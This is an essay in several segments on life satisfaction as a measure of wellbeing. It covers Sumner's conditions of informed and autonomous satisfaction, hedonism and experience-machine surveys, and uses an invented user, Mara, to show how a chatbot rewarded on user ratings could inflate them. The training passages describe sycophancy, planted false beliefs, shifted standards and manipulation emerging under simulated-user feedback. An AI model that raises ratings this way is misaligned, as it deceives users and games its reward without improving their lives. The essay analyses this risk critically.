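# Authentic Life Satisfaction as a Test for Manipulated Contentment in Conversational AI

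## Life satisfaction and the ways a chatbot can raise it

Life satisfaction is a person's evaluation of their own life as a whole. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how satisfied they are on a scale from 0 to 10. Wellbeing is a broader and more contested idea. Philosophers use the word for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than merely useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives pleasure and friendship as possible examples. Some philosophers think life satisfaction and wellbeing are nearly the same, so that a life goes well for someone when that person looks it over and approves.

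People can be satisfied with their lives for bad reasons. A husband may be content only because his wife lies to him. A woman who has known only disappointment may have learned to ask for very little. For this reason, the philosopher L. W. Sumner counts satisfaction as wellbeing only when it is informed and autonomous.

People talk to chatbots about their jobs, marriages and loneliness, and these conversations can help some of them. But a chatbot could also cause induced contentment, which is a rise in satisfaction that comes from influencing someone's beliefs, standards or mood without improving their life. On a survey, this may look the same as authentic satisfaction.

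### How researchers measure it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, advises national statistics offices on how to ask about life satisfaction. Its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). Statisticians report the average and the share of people who answer 4 or lower.

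The OECD deliberately includes the words "these days" in its life satisfaction question. It wants respondents to give a considered judgement of their lives, and has separate questions for feelings, such as how happy, worried or calm they felt yesterday. It also tells survey designers to put the satisfaction question near the start, and never straight after questions about health or household finances, because those can affect the answer.

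Psychologists who study life satisfaction reports have argued that people form a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind, rather than recall a finished score. A happy memory tends to raise the rating if people count it as part of their life, but tends to lower it if they compare the rest of their life to it. An hour with a chatbot can therefore change the rating by influencing what comes to mind.

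By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries were collecting life satisfaction data in nationally representative household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (Plant, 2025) cites response rates of about 96 to 99% for life satisfaction questions. Satisfaction scores also predict behavior, at least when the questions concern one part of life. Workers who report low job satisfaction are more likely to quit, and unhappily married people are more likely to divorce.

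Psychologists often prefer a slightly longer instrument. Ed Diener, Robert Emmons, Randy Larsen and Sharon Griffin published the Satisfaction with Life Scale in 1985, and it takes about a minute to fill in, according to the University of Illinois' *Satisfaction With Life Scale*. The form, reproduced in *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024), has five statements. Respondents rate how much they agree that their life is close to their ideal, that its conditions are excellent, that they are satisfied with it, that they have so far got the important things they want, and that they would change almost nothing if they lived it over. Each rating is from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals range from 5 to 35. A total of 20 is neutral, 31 or more means "extremely satisfied", and 9 or less means "extremely dissatisfied".

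Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of this scale in *Life satisfaction around the world*. They gave it to 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages. The five answers were related in the same way everywhere, as they should be if they reflect one underlying judgement. With some statistical allowances, the researchers could compare average scores across all but three of the national groups, although they recruited mostly online, so these are not random samples of each country. People in different countries may also have different things in mind when they answer. Swami and colleagues describe earlier interviews in which German participants thought about basic needs, such as having somewhere to live, while Chinese participants thought about good living conditions, such as a high income.

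The scale's inventors did not consider that variation a defect. In a passage reproduced on the psychology blog Replication Index, Diener and his colleagues explain that people judge their satisfaction by comparing their circumstances with a standard they set for themselves. A rating can therefore change when a person's view of how their life is going changes, or when their standard does.

### Four views of what makes a life go well

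Whether a higher score is good news depends on what wellbeing is. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three families, a classification that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls "now-standard" even as it argues against it. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is a matter of feeling more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge, love and friendship, are good for people whether or not they care about them. Life satisfaction theorists, most prominently Sumner, are usually treated as a fourth family. They hold that wellbeing depends on a person's own positive evaluation of their life.

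These views agree about most lives and differ only in slightly odd cases. An earlier version of Plant's paper, which he wrote for the Happier Lives Institute, describes a struggling painter who is poor, rejected and miserable but firmly judges that painting is the best life for her. Hedonists have to say she would be better off as a cheerful accountant, but life satisfaction theorists disagree. In another case from the same paper, a person wants there to be cheese on the moon. Somebody puts cheese there without telling them, so their desire comes true but they are no more satisfied with anything.

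Plant doubts that there are really four families. He argues that to judge how your life is going, you have to compare it with how you want it to go overall, so the life satisfaction theory is just a desire theory that counts only "global" desires, meaning desires about your life as a whole. Parfit had introduced that restriction to deal with a thought experiment in which you become addicted to a harmless drug and receive a free dose every morning. You now have a strong desire that is satisfied daily, but it seems absurd to say that this makes your life better. Counting only global desires avoids the problem, since few people, looking at their lives as a whole, want to be addicts.

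The philosopher Daniel Haybron says that desire satisfaction is getting what you want, and life satisfaction is thinking you're getting it. Plant quotes this contrast and finds it too crude, because some desire theorists care only about what the person believes, while Sumner, the leading life satisfaction theorist, cares whether the beliefs are true. Plant seems right that the contrast doesn't cleanly separate the two families of theories. It still matters a great deal for chatbots, because changing what someone thinks they have is often much easier than changing what they have.

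### Training on human approval

Most chatbots start out as a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of writing to predict the next word. That alone doesn't make it a pleasant or useful thing to talk to, so developers add a further stage. They show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. From many thousands of these choices they train a preference model, a second program that predicts which reply people will prefer. In the usual version it assigns each reply a score r, and the scores fit together like this:

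P(a person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two replies have the same score, the preference model predicts that people are equally likely to pick either one. If reply A scores 2 points higher, it predicts that about 88% of people will pick A. The developers then use the score as the reward, the number a system is trained to increase. The chatbot produces replies, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more common.

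Training on human ratings works well, but raters can only reward what looks good to them. Suppose somebody shares a hopeless business plan, and one reply praises it while another explains what is wrong with it. If raters tend to prefer the praise, the training will produce more praise. Agreement or flattery that the facts do not justify is called sycophancy.

A hired rater who compares two replies and moves on to the next pair is hard to influence. When the reward comes from a user over weeks of conversation, the chatbot's earlier replies have had time to affect the person giving the later ratings. Similarly, a restaurant that depends on its diners' scores can cook better food, or it can pour everyone a lot of wine before the comment cards come round. If the owner keeps doing whatever came before a good evening's scores, the restaurant will end up pouring more wine, even if nobody planned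 it. Training works the same way, since it strengthens whatever preceded a high reward and keeps no separate record of why the reward was high. Experimenters who trained language models on feedback from simulated users have seen manipulation emerge in this way.

The standard picture of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, leaves this possibility out. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) write that researchers have kept the problem tractable by assuming that human goals are stable, settled in advance and independent of interaction with the machine. They think all three assumptions are false and will become more harmful as chatbots remember past conversations, adapt to one user and take on tasks in that user's life. They support this mostly by argument, and they say the question has had surprisingly little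 empirical attention. Most of what scientists know about people and conversational machines comes from single-session experiments.

A developer worried about sycophancy might decide to reward something weightier than approval of a reply, and life satisfaction is a natural candidate. Advice that pleases someone at first but ruins their month would probably do badly on it. But the user still gives the rating, and the chatbot can still influence the standards behind it. Plant gives an example in which a change of standards is enough to change the rating. Yesterday you decided that all that matters in life is having studied some philosophy, which you have, so your life could not be going better. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England, which you are not, so your life could not be going worse. Nothing has changed except your mind. Plant means this as an objection to the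 life satisfaction theory, but it is just as much a warning against using the rating as a reward.

### Mara: an invented example

Mara and the numbers that follow are invented. She has moved to a new city and is lonely. She judges her life by friendship and comfort, and cares about friendship four times as much, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. She currently rates her friendships 2 out of 10 and her comfort 5, so her rating of her life is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6.

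She starts talking to a chatbot most evenings. Here are four ways the next six months could go.

- **Help.** The chatbot helps her find a choir and rehearse an awkward invitation to a colleague. By spring she has real friends.
- **False belief.** The chatbot's replies convince her that a few people who occasionally answer her messages are devoted to her. They hardly think of her.
- **Shifted standards.** The conversations keep coming back to the idea that friendship is overrated and a quiet, pleasant evening is what counts. Mara comes to agree. She knows perfectly well that she has no friends and no longer much minds.
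- **Comfort.** The chatbot is good company and her evenings are much nicer. She still thinks friendship matters most and still knows she lacks it.

| Case | Friendship, in fact | Friendship, as she sees it | Comfort | Weights (friendship / comfort) | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Help | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 6.8 |
| False belief | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 7.6 |
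| Shifted standards | 2 | 2 | 9 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Comfort | 2 | 2 | 9 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 3.4 |

Mara gives her two highest ratings in the cases where her friendships did not improve and she either stopped noticing or stopped caring. If her rating were the reward, training would favour both of these outcomes over helping her.

False belief and shifted standards each raise her rating by 5.0 points. With false belief, 4.8 of those points come from friendship that doesn't exist. With shifted standards, 0.8 come from extra comfort and 4.2 from the new weights. Her life with shifted standards is the same as in the comfort case on every number in the table, but she rates it more than twice as high.

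The comfort case is harder to classify than the others. Mara cares about comfort and now has more of it, so by her own standards her life has improved in one respect. The four families of theory will disagree about whether one should want this sort of improvement from a chatbot.

The example's numbers were chosen to produce its result. If the chatbot's help had brought her friendships up to 9, she would have rated her life 8.4, and help would have raised her rating the most. But making a friend depends on other people, time and luck, while a belief or a standard can shift in conversation, which is what a chatbot has to work with. Changing beliefs or standards will therefore probably raise ratings more than help does fairly often.

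Asking Mara more questions helps with only some of this. The OECD has a separate question on satisfaction with personal relationships. If her standards have shifted but she still judges friendship as strictly as she used to, she might well give a low answer, and the gap between that answer and her 7.6 would be a clue. If she holds a false belief, she would answer 8.

The weighted sum is a simplification, and none of the four families of theory is committed to it. The OECD does not assume that the parts of a life evaluation add up to the whole. Haybron doubts that most people have a settled way of adding up what matters to them, because life is "full of apples and oranges", and concludes that an overall verdict is bound to be rather arbitrary. Plant answers that if people are the authorities on their own lives, they may do the sum however they like. Even if Mara does no sum at all, she needs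 some idea of how her life is going and of what would be good enough, and a chatbot that talks to her every evening can affect both.

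## Sumner's theory: satisfaction counts when it is informed and autonomous

In Sumner's theory, Mara's satisfaction with her life is authentic if it is both informed and autonomous. Roughly, it is informed if it would last after she learned the truth about her life. It is autonomous if the standards by which she judges her life are her own. Sumner (1996) argues in *Welfare, happiness, and ethics* that a person's wellbeing consists in authentic happiness.

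Hawkins (2008), in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, describes happiness in Sumner's theory as a stable, positive attitude towards the conditions of your life. You judge that your life, on balance, measures up to your standards or expectations, and you also find it rewarding or feel fulfilled by it.

In theory, a person could judge that everything is going well and feel little about it. Plant doubts that this happens in practice, but he thinks only the judgement can explain why satisfaction would matter so much. If satisfaction mattered because it feels good, every other pleasant feeling ought to matter too, and the theory would become hedonism.

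Sumner started from hedonism and kept part of it. In an earlier article, *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) points out that the same sensation can matter to people in very different ways. After a lobotomy, some patients report that they still feel their pain but no longer mind it. Sumner remembers how his legs hurt after his first marathon, and says he would have felt cheated without the pain because it reminded him of what he had done. He concludes that what makes a life better or worse is how a person responds to their situation as a whole, including their hopes, values and expectations. He calls the good response enjoyment and the bad one suffering, and reserves pleasure and pain for bodily sensations.

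Sumner also thinks the hedonists were right that nothing can make your life better or worse unless it affects your experience. So someone who wants there to be cheese on the moon gains nothing if somebody secretly puts it there. Desires that come true after your death are an even odder case, because the benefit would arrive either when nobody is left to receive it or while you are still alive, which would mean the future had changed the past.

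### Why feeling content is not enough

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. In it, a machine can give you any experiences you like while you float in a tank. You would forget you had plugged in, and everything would seem real. If all that matters is how your life feels from the inside, you should be willing to plug in for good, but many people aren't.

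Sumner is cautious about the experience machine argument. People may refuse to plug in because they worry about power cuts or sadists running the machine, and it is hard to set such worries aside even when a philosopher tells them to. He also thinks it would be "excessively puritanical" to insist that an evening of illusion is always worse for you than what you would otherwise have done. And perhaps the life of the person in the tank is going very well for them but is unworthy of a human being, in which case the thought experiment gives us no evidence about wellbeing.

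Sumner is persuaded by a more ordinary case, in which you have counted on your achievements or other people's affection and then discover that it was all an elaborate deception. You would probably be hurt and angry, and the obvious explanation is that you cared about how things were as well as how they seemed. Sumner quotes the philosopher James Griffin, who says that in important areas of his life he prefers "bitter truth to comfortable delusion" because it would make his life better for him. If all that counts is how a life feels, Griffin should be indifferent between real love and a perfect imitation. Sumner objects that this overrides Griffin's own view of what matters to him.

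I think this is the best argument for the theory because it assumes only that some people want parts of their lives to be real, and that a theory of what is good for them should account for that. It does not assume that truth is good for everybody.

Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, sets out the standard example. A businessman reaches the end of his life believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is sound. In fact, his wife has been unfaithful, his children have been nice to him so they could borrow the car, and his neighbours have wanted his donations. His partner has been embezzling, and the company will soon go bankrupt. Hedonists have to say that his life went very well, since he enjoyed it and never found out, but Sumner finds this unconvincing.

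### The information condition

The simplest remedy, requiring that the beliefs behind a person's satisfaction be true, is too strict. Suppose a man has always enjoyed the family story that his grandfather was a war hero. If he learned that his grandfather had spent the war peeling potatoes, he might be just as satisfied with his life as before. The rule would then discount his satisfaction because of an error that doesn't matter to him.

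One could instead require justified beliefs, the kind a sensible person would form on the evidence. But the businessman might still meet that requirement, since everybody around him was acting and he may have had excellent evidence. Sumner objects more generally that such a requirement "presumes to dictate to individuals" how much it should matter to them that they fall short of ideal knowledge, which he thinks is for them to decide (1996, quoted in Tupa 2010, *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare*).

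So he lets the person's own reaction settle it. You are informed enough when learning more would not lead you to evaluate your life differently. Nor do you have to know everything, because only the parts of your life that clearly matter to you are relevant. Write S for a person's present rating of their life, T for all the relevant truths taken together, and S(T) for the rating the same person would give if they knew T. The information condition is then

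S(T) = S

The truths have to be taken together because a single one can mislead. Mara's rating might fall if she learned that a friend had skipped her birthday, then recover if she learned that the friend had been in hospital. On a very literal reading, her original rating would fail the test because one true fact could have lowered it. It seems fairer to ask what her rating would be once she knew the whole story.

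Mara's numbers show how this differs from hedonism and from a rule that beliefs be true. In the false belief case, 4.8 of her 7.6 points come from friendship that doesn't exist. Let k be how much it matters to her, from 0 to 1, that the friendship is real as well as apparent. Then

S(T) = 7.6 − 4.8k

Sumner doesn't use k, but it expresses the disagreement quite well. Hedonists in effect set k at 0 for everybody, since they hold that an undetected illusion does not reduce well-being. Requiring true beliefs is roughly like setting k at 1 for everybody. Sumner lets each person set their own k. If Mara cares fully about whether her friends are real, her informed rating is 2.8. If she cares half as much, it is 5.2, and if she doesn't care at all, it stays at 7.6.

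The businessman has the same freedom. Once he knew everything, he might say that his life was a farce and had not gone well, or that people had cheated him but it was a great life anyway. Petersen quotes Sumner's remark that there is "no right answer" to how we should react when we look back with better information. How well the businessman's life went depends on which he would say.

Some critics think this gives the individual too much power. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that Sumner's account of the conditions of authenticity leads him to an extreme form of subjectivism. There is also a practical worry, since k is one of Mara's attitudes and a chatbot can influence it. Evening after evening, its replies might encourage her to think that it hardly matters whether affection is real so long as it is comforting. If she came to believe that, she could learn the truth about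 her friends, keep her 7.6 and pass the information condition. Sumner needs the autonomy condition to deal with people whose standards have been tampered with in this way.

### What happens to a rating that fails

Suppose Mara would no longer rate her life satisfaction at 7.6 if she knew the truth. Sumner's wording doesn't settle what follows for her wellbeing. Tupa distinguishes several readings of Sumner's view and argues that Sumner's own arguments, followed to their conclusion, support a slightly but significantly different position from the one he states.

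Petersen mostly treats the condition as a strict requirement, so satisfaction that fails it is not wellbeing at all. He uses a hospital visit to show why this is uncomfortable. You have time to visit one of two dying people, neither of whom you like. One would be overjoyed because he would think you had come out of affection, though he would disown that joy if he knew you had come to ease your conscience. The other knows why you come and would be slightly cheered. Sumner also holds that only wellbeing matters morally in its own right. Combined with the strict requirement, this implies that the first man's joy should not count at all in your decision, and Petersen thinks that can't be right.

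Petersen notes that Sumner mentions a gentler possibility, that inauthentic happiness counts for less than authentic happiness. This would give the first patient's joy some weight. But Petersen points out that being informed and autonomous would then no longer be necessary for wellbeing, and Sumner says they are necessary, at least for adults with ordinary abilities.

The remaining possibility is to replace the failed rating with the informed one, so that Mara's wellbeing is S(T). This fits Sumner's treatment of the businessman best, because there the informed verdict determines how well his life went, which could be at any level. It also gives Mara a wellbeing score, whereas the strict reading only rejects her rating.

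Replacement is hard to reconcile with Sumner's claim that nothing affects your wellbeing unless it affects your experience. Mara has never felt herself to be living a life she would rate 2.8, so if that is her level of wellbeing, facts outside her experience have made her worse off than she thinks. I would loosen Sumner's claim rather than give up replacement. Tupa agrees with the philosopher David Boonin that a woman who is raped is worse off even if she never learns of it. That judgment is easier to explain if her wellbeing depends on what she would say if she knew, rather than only on what she has experienced.

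The conditions also give implausible results for misery. In another of Petersen's examples, a stranger points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy. Your terror depended on a false belief, so on the strict reading those ten seconds were not bad for you, which is absurd. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, thinks the problem is general. He argues that it is implausible that unhappiness must be informed and autonomous to be bad for you, even if it is plausible that happiness must be so to be good for you.

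The toy gun also shows that "what the informed person would say" can mean two things. If you had known at the time that the gun was a toy, you would hardly have been frightened. Looking back now that you know, you will still say that those ten seconds were dreadful, and only this answer gets the case right. The two answers could also differ for Mara. Had she known in March that her friends were barely aware of her, she would have rated her life 2.8 then. Looking back in June, she might decide that the spring had been happy anyway. Petersen adds that a person's informed verdicts on the same period may keep changing as they get older, and that Sumner does not explain which of them has authority.

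### The autonomy condition

Information can't do much for people whose standards are the problem. Sumner takes his examples from a 1987 passage by the economist Amartya Sen, which Hawkins reproduces, about people with few opportunities and little hope, such as a beggar, a landless labourer and a dominated housewife. Such people may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and suppress their suffering to get through the day. If we measured their wellbeing by their happiness, we would conclude that their deprivation had harmed them rather little, which Sen considers a serious ethical mistake. A preference or standard that has shrunk to fit poor circumstances is called an adaptive preference.

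Hawkins notes that Sen's talk of suppressed suffering suggests information might be enough after all, since the housewife could be reminded of what she has pushed out of mind. Sumner instead suspects that indoctrination or exploitation has lowered or distorted the standards by which such people judge their lives. On his account, they lack autonomy because they have never had the chance to form their own values.

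Hawkins gives the housewife a fuller story to show why he has a point. She grew up believing that a wife should obey her husband, and that men and boys should eat first when food is short. She is hungry, tired and often lonely. Even if she learned all about the healthier and more pleasant lives that other women lead, she might still think those lives are wrong for a woman. The facts could change her mind if her values rested on a factual mistake, such as the belief that women are less intelligent than men, but people's values don't always rest on facts so directly.

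Sumner can't say that her values are bad, because he has promised to let people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. According to Hawkins, Sumner has to remain neutral about which values belong in a good life, and any method he uses to sort good judgements from bad ones should be one that the person herself could accept. Nearly everybody agrees that information improves judgement. Perhaps most people would also agree that they don't want to live by values somebody else planted in them for bad reasons.

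Hawkins finds some support for this in Deepa Mehta's film *Water*, about Hindu widows in the 1930s who must live in poverty and beg. A young man suggests to one of them, Shakuntala, that the rules have no deep religious meaning, and that families invented them to save the cost of feeding widows. She is shocked, and by the end of the film she helps a seven-year-old widow escape. She already knew how hard her life was, but she learns from him where her values came from.

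This is why Sumner favours a historical account of autonomy, one that looks at how a person came by their values rather than at what the values are. For him, autonomous people need not be independent or unconventional, and somebody could value obedience autonomously. He accepts that upbringing and society have shaped everyone's values to some extent, so the difficulty is to separate ordinary influence from the sort that makes a value not really yours. He does not settle on a final answer and says he would like to combine the best parts of several theories, but he finds John Christman's the most promising.

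### Christman's historical test

Christman, a philosopher, proposed his test in 1991. Hawkins sets out how it works for a person who holds some value:

1. Trace how the person came to hold the value.
2. Ask whether the circumstances made it impossible for them to reflect on what was happening.
3. If they could reflect, ask whether they would have resisted acquiring the value, had they been attending to the process as it took place.
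4. If they couldn't reflect, ask whether they would have resisted in circumstances where they could, and did, attend to the process.

The value is the person's own only if they would not have resisted. The fourth step is needed because some methods work by preventing thought. A sect that keeps its recruits awake for days might meet very little resistance, but that should not count in the sect's favour.

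The test is what people would have done if they had examined their upbringing, since requiring them to have examined it would disqualify almost everyone. In later work Christman put more emphasis on the person's attitude to the value itself, given its history, because people sometimes acquire good values in bad ways. A woman whose father bullied her into practising the piano might object strongly to the bullying and still be glad that she loves music. Christman also came to describe feeling alienated from the value as the sign of trouble.

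Hawkins objects that what people would resist depends on the values they already have, so a girl who trusts her teachers might watch them indoctrinate her and see nothing wrong.

According to Petersen, Sumner would have us treat a person's view of their own life as an authoritative guide to their wellbeing if they are suitably informed and nothing suggests that they lack autonomy. Sumner does not want these tests run on everyone who reports being satisfied, and the burden of proof is on whoever doubts them. This protects people from experts who think they know better. Somebody who disapproves of Mara's quiet evenings can't dismiss her rating merely by saying that no sensible person would be content with them. They need a reason to think that something has gone wrong with her information or with the way she formed her standards.

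The two conditions apply only to those who can meet them. For animals and small children, Sumner requires only the ability to enjoy and suffer, so a toddler's happiness doesn't have to pass Christman's test.

### The four cases

The table below shows whether each of Mara's ratings counts under Sumner's theory. When a rating fails, the last column replaces it with the one she would give if the fault were corrected.

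| Case | Her rating | Informed? | Autonomous? | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 6.8 | Yes | Yes | 6.8 |
| False belief | 7.6 | No | Yes | 2.8 |
| Shifted standards | 7.6 | Yes | Depends on how she came by them | 3.4 if not, 7.6 if so |
| Comfort | 3.4 | Yes | Yes | 3.4 |

In the false-belief case, Mara's standards haven't changed, and by those standards she wants real friends. Once she knows that she has none, her rating is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8, which is 0.2 above where she started because she is more comfortable. The figure assumes that she cares fully about whether the friendships are real and that the news doesn't spoil her evenings. It is meant to capture her settled judgement rather than what she would say ten minutes after hearing the news.

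On the strict reading, her satisfaction isn't wellbeing. If inauthentic satisfaction instead counted for half, her 7.6 would be worth 3.8, more than she gets in the comfort case, where nothing has misled her. A theory meant to distinguish a better life from a successful deception should not give that result, so any discount would have to be more than half.

Mara's standards have shifted, but she passes the information condition because she already knows that she has no friends and that her evenings are pleasant. Telling her again would change nothing. One could argue that how the chatbot influenced her is also relevant information, and that she might rate her life differently if she knew about it, as Shakuntala might. Sumner leaves the origin of people's values to the autonomy condition, and keeping the two conditions separate is clearer. They do overlap, though, since in practice people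 may revise their rating of their life after learning facts about either their life or their values.

Because she could have stopped to think at any time, the result of Christman's test depends on whether she would have resisted had she been attending to the process. If she had seen six months of messages side by side and noticed how often they returned to the same theme, she might have closed the app. In that case the new standards are not hers. But she might instead have thought that the messages made a good case, and that she had always cared about friendship mainly because other people did. In that case her 7.6 stands. The other numbers in the example are the same in both cases.

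If the new standards are not Mara's own, the obvious replacement is her former weights, which lower her rating to 3.4, as in the comfort case. When someone lacks information, Sumner's general answer is to ask them again when they know more. There is no equally general answer when someone lacks autonomy. Sen's housewife has no former standards to go back to, since by Sumner's own description such people never had the chance to form any. Sumner can deny that her satisfaction shows she is doing well, but his theory gives no obvious way to work out what her rating should have been.

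When a chatbot helps Mara find a choir, her satisfaction easily meets both conditions. She has the friends she thinks she has, and she judges them by the standards she already had. The chatbot's help doesn't count against her satisfaction, any more than a neighbour's would.

Comfort also passes Sumner's test. Mara knows that the chatbot is a chatbot and that she is still lonely, and she hasn't changed her mind about what matters. Under Sumner's theory, her rise from 2.6 to 3.4 is therefore a real but small improvement. If the pleasant evenings are also keeping her from the choir, her 3.4 still counts, but she is worse off than she would have been at 6.8.

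## The view that contentment counts however it was produced

Hedonists see no reason to correct Mara's ratings as Sumner does. If she believes people love her and never learns otherwise, she has the same warm feelings that real friends would have given her, and for a hedonist nothing else counts. Knowing the truth and forming your own values can be useful, because people who are wrong about their lives tend to run into trouble, but hedonists think authenticity adds nothing to wellbeing if the trouble never comes.

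Anyone who thinks this has to explain why so many people react badly to the deceived businessman, who enjoyed his whole life.

### Explaining away the businessman

Petersen borrows an explanation from the philosopher Fred Feldman for why we recoil from the deceived businessman's life. It is hard to imagine a deception on this scale that never comes to light. In real life we would overhear something, notice that our families were acting, or grow suspicious, and then we would be miserable. So we may be picturing a man who finds out, although the businessman never does. Petersen thinks a similar failure of imagination could explain why people refuse to believe in a happy slave.

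This probably accounts for some of the reaction. But suppose a biographer discovers the truth after the businessman's death. She knows he never found out, rather than having to imagine it, and she may still feel sorry for him. A hedonist could reply that her pity is a habit she formed in ordinary cases, where people do find out.

Petersen also points out that we don't know what the businessman wanted to know. Petersen guesses that more people would hesitate to deny that his life went well if he preferred not to learn things about it that might spoil his enjoyment.

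That depends on why he would rather not know. Perhaps he has thought about it and doesn't mind whether his wife is faithful so long as she is kind to him. In that case the truth wouldn't change his evaluation, and Sumner agrees that his satisfaction counts. Or perhaps he minds so much that he couldn't bear to find out, in which case his satisfaction fails the information condition. Telling him might be cruel, but the affair could still make his life worse. The difficult case is a man who sincerely prefers the pleasant falsehood but would still go to pieces if he heard the truth. Sumner goes by what the man would say once he knew, and the man could fairly ask why his present preference counts for less.

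### The toy gun and false misery

Petersen's toy gun is a harder case for Sumner, because the victim's terror rested on a false belief too. Petersen adds that, on Sumner's view, a victim who never learned the gun was a toy would never know whether those ten seconds had been bad for him. Since anyone may be wrong about something important, none of us could be sure our lives contain any wellbeing now. Petersen thinks this misuses the word "wellbeing", and Sumner himself wants a theory of wellbeing to fit ordinary usage.

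The argument's point about knowledge is weaker than its point about the terror, which is harder to explain away. The businessman is wrong about how well his life is going, so a theory that takes his case seriously must allow for such mistakes.

Sumner could apply the information condition only to satisfaction, so that the terror of the gunman's victim would count in full and the businessman's contentment would not. But he would need a reason for treating them differently. He might say that satisfaction includes a judgement, which can be mistaken, while terror is just a painful feeling. But joy is also just a feeling. If someone believes for ten seconds that she has won the lottery, a hedonist will ask why her delight counts for nothing when the victim's fear counts in full.

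A better reply is to include the experience itself among the relevant truths, so that the victim's informed verdict covers the fear as well as the toy. Sumner then needs no asymmetry. By the same rule, Mara's more comfortable evenings in the false belief case count a little in her favor. This concedes to the hedonists that pleasure based on a mistake can be good for you, but it differs from their view because Mara decides how much the pleasure matters.

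### What people choose when they consider the experience machine

Philosophers long assumed that almost everyone would refuse Nozick's experience machine because they want their lives to be real. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the original story to first-year students, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 71% of participants in a later study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven also refused. But about a third of the students who refused in Weijers' survey gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction.

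The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine thought experiment. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, he asked undergraduates to imagine that a man came to their door one Saturday and told them their whole life so far had been a computer program. He then asked whether they would like to be unplugged. He told some students nothing about their real life, and others that they were really in a maximum security prison in West Virginia or were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Of the first group, 54% chose reality, compared with 13% of those told they were prisoners and half of those told they were millionaires.

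De Brigard concluded that people "value their status quo", whether or not it is real. Status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, would explain why people who think they are in reality want to stay there and why many who think they are in the machine do too. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends this explanation and adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

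De Brigard had only 24 students in each group, so the gap between 54% and 50% is one student. The philosopher Basil Smith objected to the small samples and to an imbalance in the story, since people who leave De Brigard's machine seem to lose everyone they know. Smith's version stressed that people who left would have to start again. He tried it on a more varied group in two countries, and 71% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's closest equivalent.

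De Brigard's version is also biased, because the machine is now what people are used to. Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He asked students to advise a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Slightly more than half recommended the machine. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points of the 40-point difference from Nozick's original to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to balancing the stranger's past.

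In 2018 Weijers also tested whether people's attachment to reality is an attachment to other people. He offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a very pleasant machine. In the version he gave another 101, all their friends and relatives had already gone into machines of their own, so the participants would never see them again either way.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's choice involves pleasure as well as reality, because the machine offers him a far more enjoyable life. He rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy and Boris would never know which one he was in.

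| Survey | Choice | People | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an unknown life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Advise Boris, whose machine life is much more pleasant | about 80 | about 45% |
| Weijers | Enter a very pleasant machine | 140 | 58% |
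| Weijers | The same, after friends and family have entered theirs | 101 | 32% |
| Rowland | Advise Boris, with both lives equally pleasant | 81 | 90% |

Attachment to the familiar clearly explains part of the refusal to plug in, so the usual 84% overstates how much people care about reality in itself. But the surveys don't support the hedonists either. In Rowland's version, pleasure gives no reason to prefer either option, and Boris will never discover anything. Feldman thinks we fail to imagine that second condition. Still, 73 of 81 people chose reality, and most of them said that reality matters in itself. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

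A forced choice between equally happy lives shows which one people prefer but not how strongly, because even someone who cares only slightly about reality will choose the real one. Rowland thinks many people value both reality and pleasure but give pleasure more weight, which would explain why so many would stay in the machine when the alternative is prison and far fewer when it is life in Monaco.

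Weijers' 2018 result raises a different problem for hedonists. His machine supplies improved versions of your friends and family, so your experience of them should be at least as good as before. Yet 26% more of the sample chose reality when the actual people were still there. Respondents may have been worrying about the people they would leave behind, although he told them to ignore this. If not, they wanted to be with particular people, not just to feel as if they were.

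Hedonists can still say that people want many things that aren't good for them, and the surveys can't rule that out. But Sumner doesn't need everyone to agree about the experience machine, because he lets each person decide how much reality matters.

### Plant's case against life satisfaction

Someone who rejects Sumner's conditions might keep life satisfaction as the measure of wellbeing and accept every rating. Plant argues in his 2025 paper that this is a mistake, and that adding the conditions back doesn't help. He is sympathetic to hedonism, though the paper doesn't argue for it.

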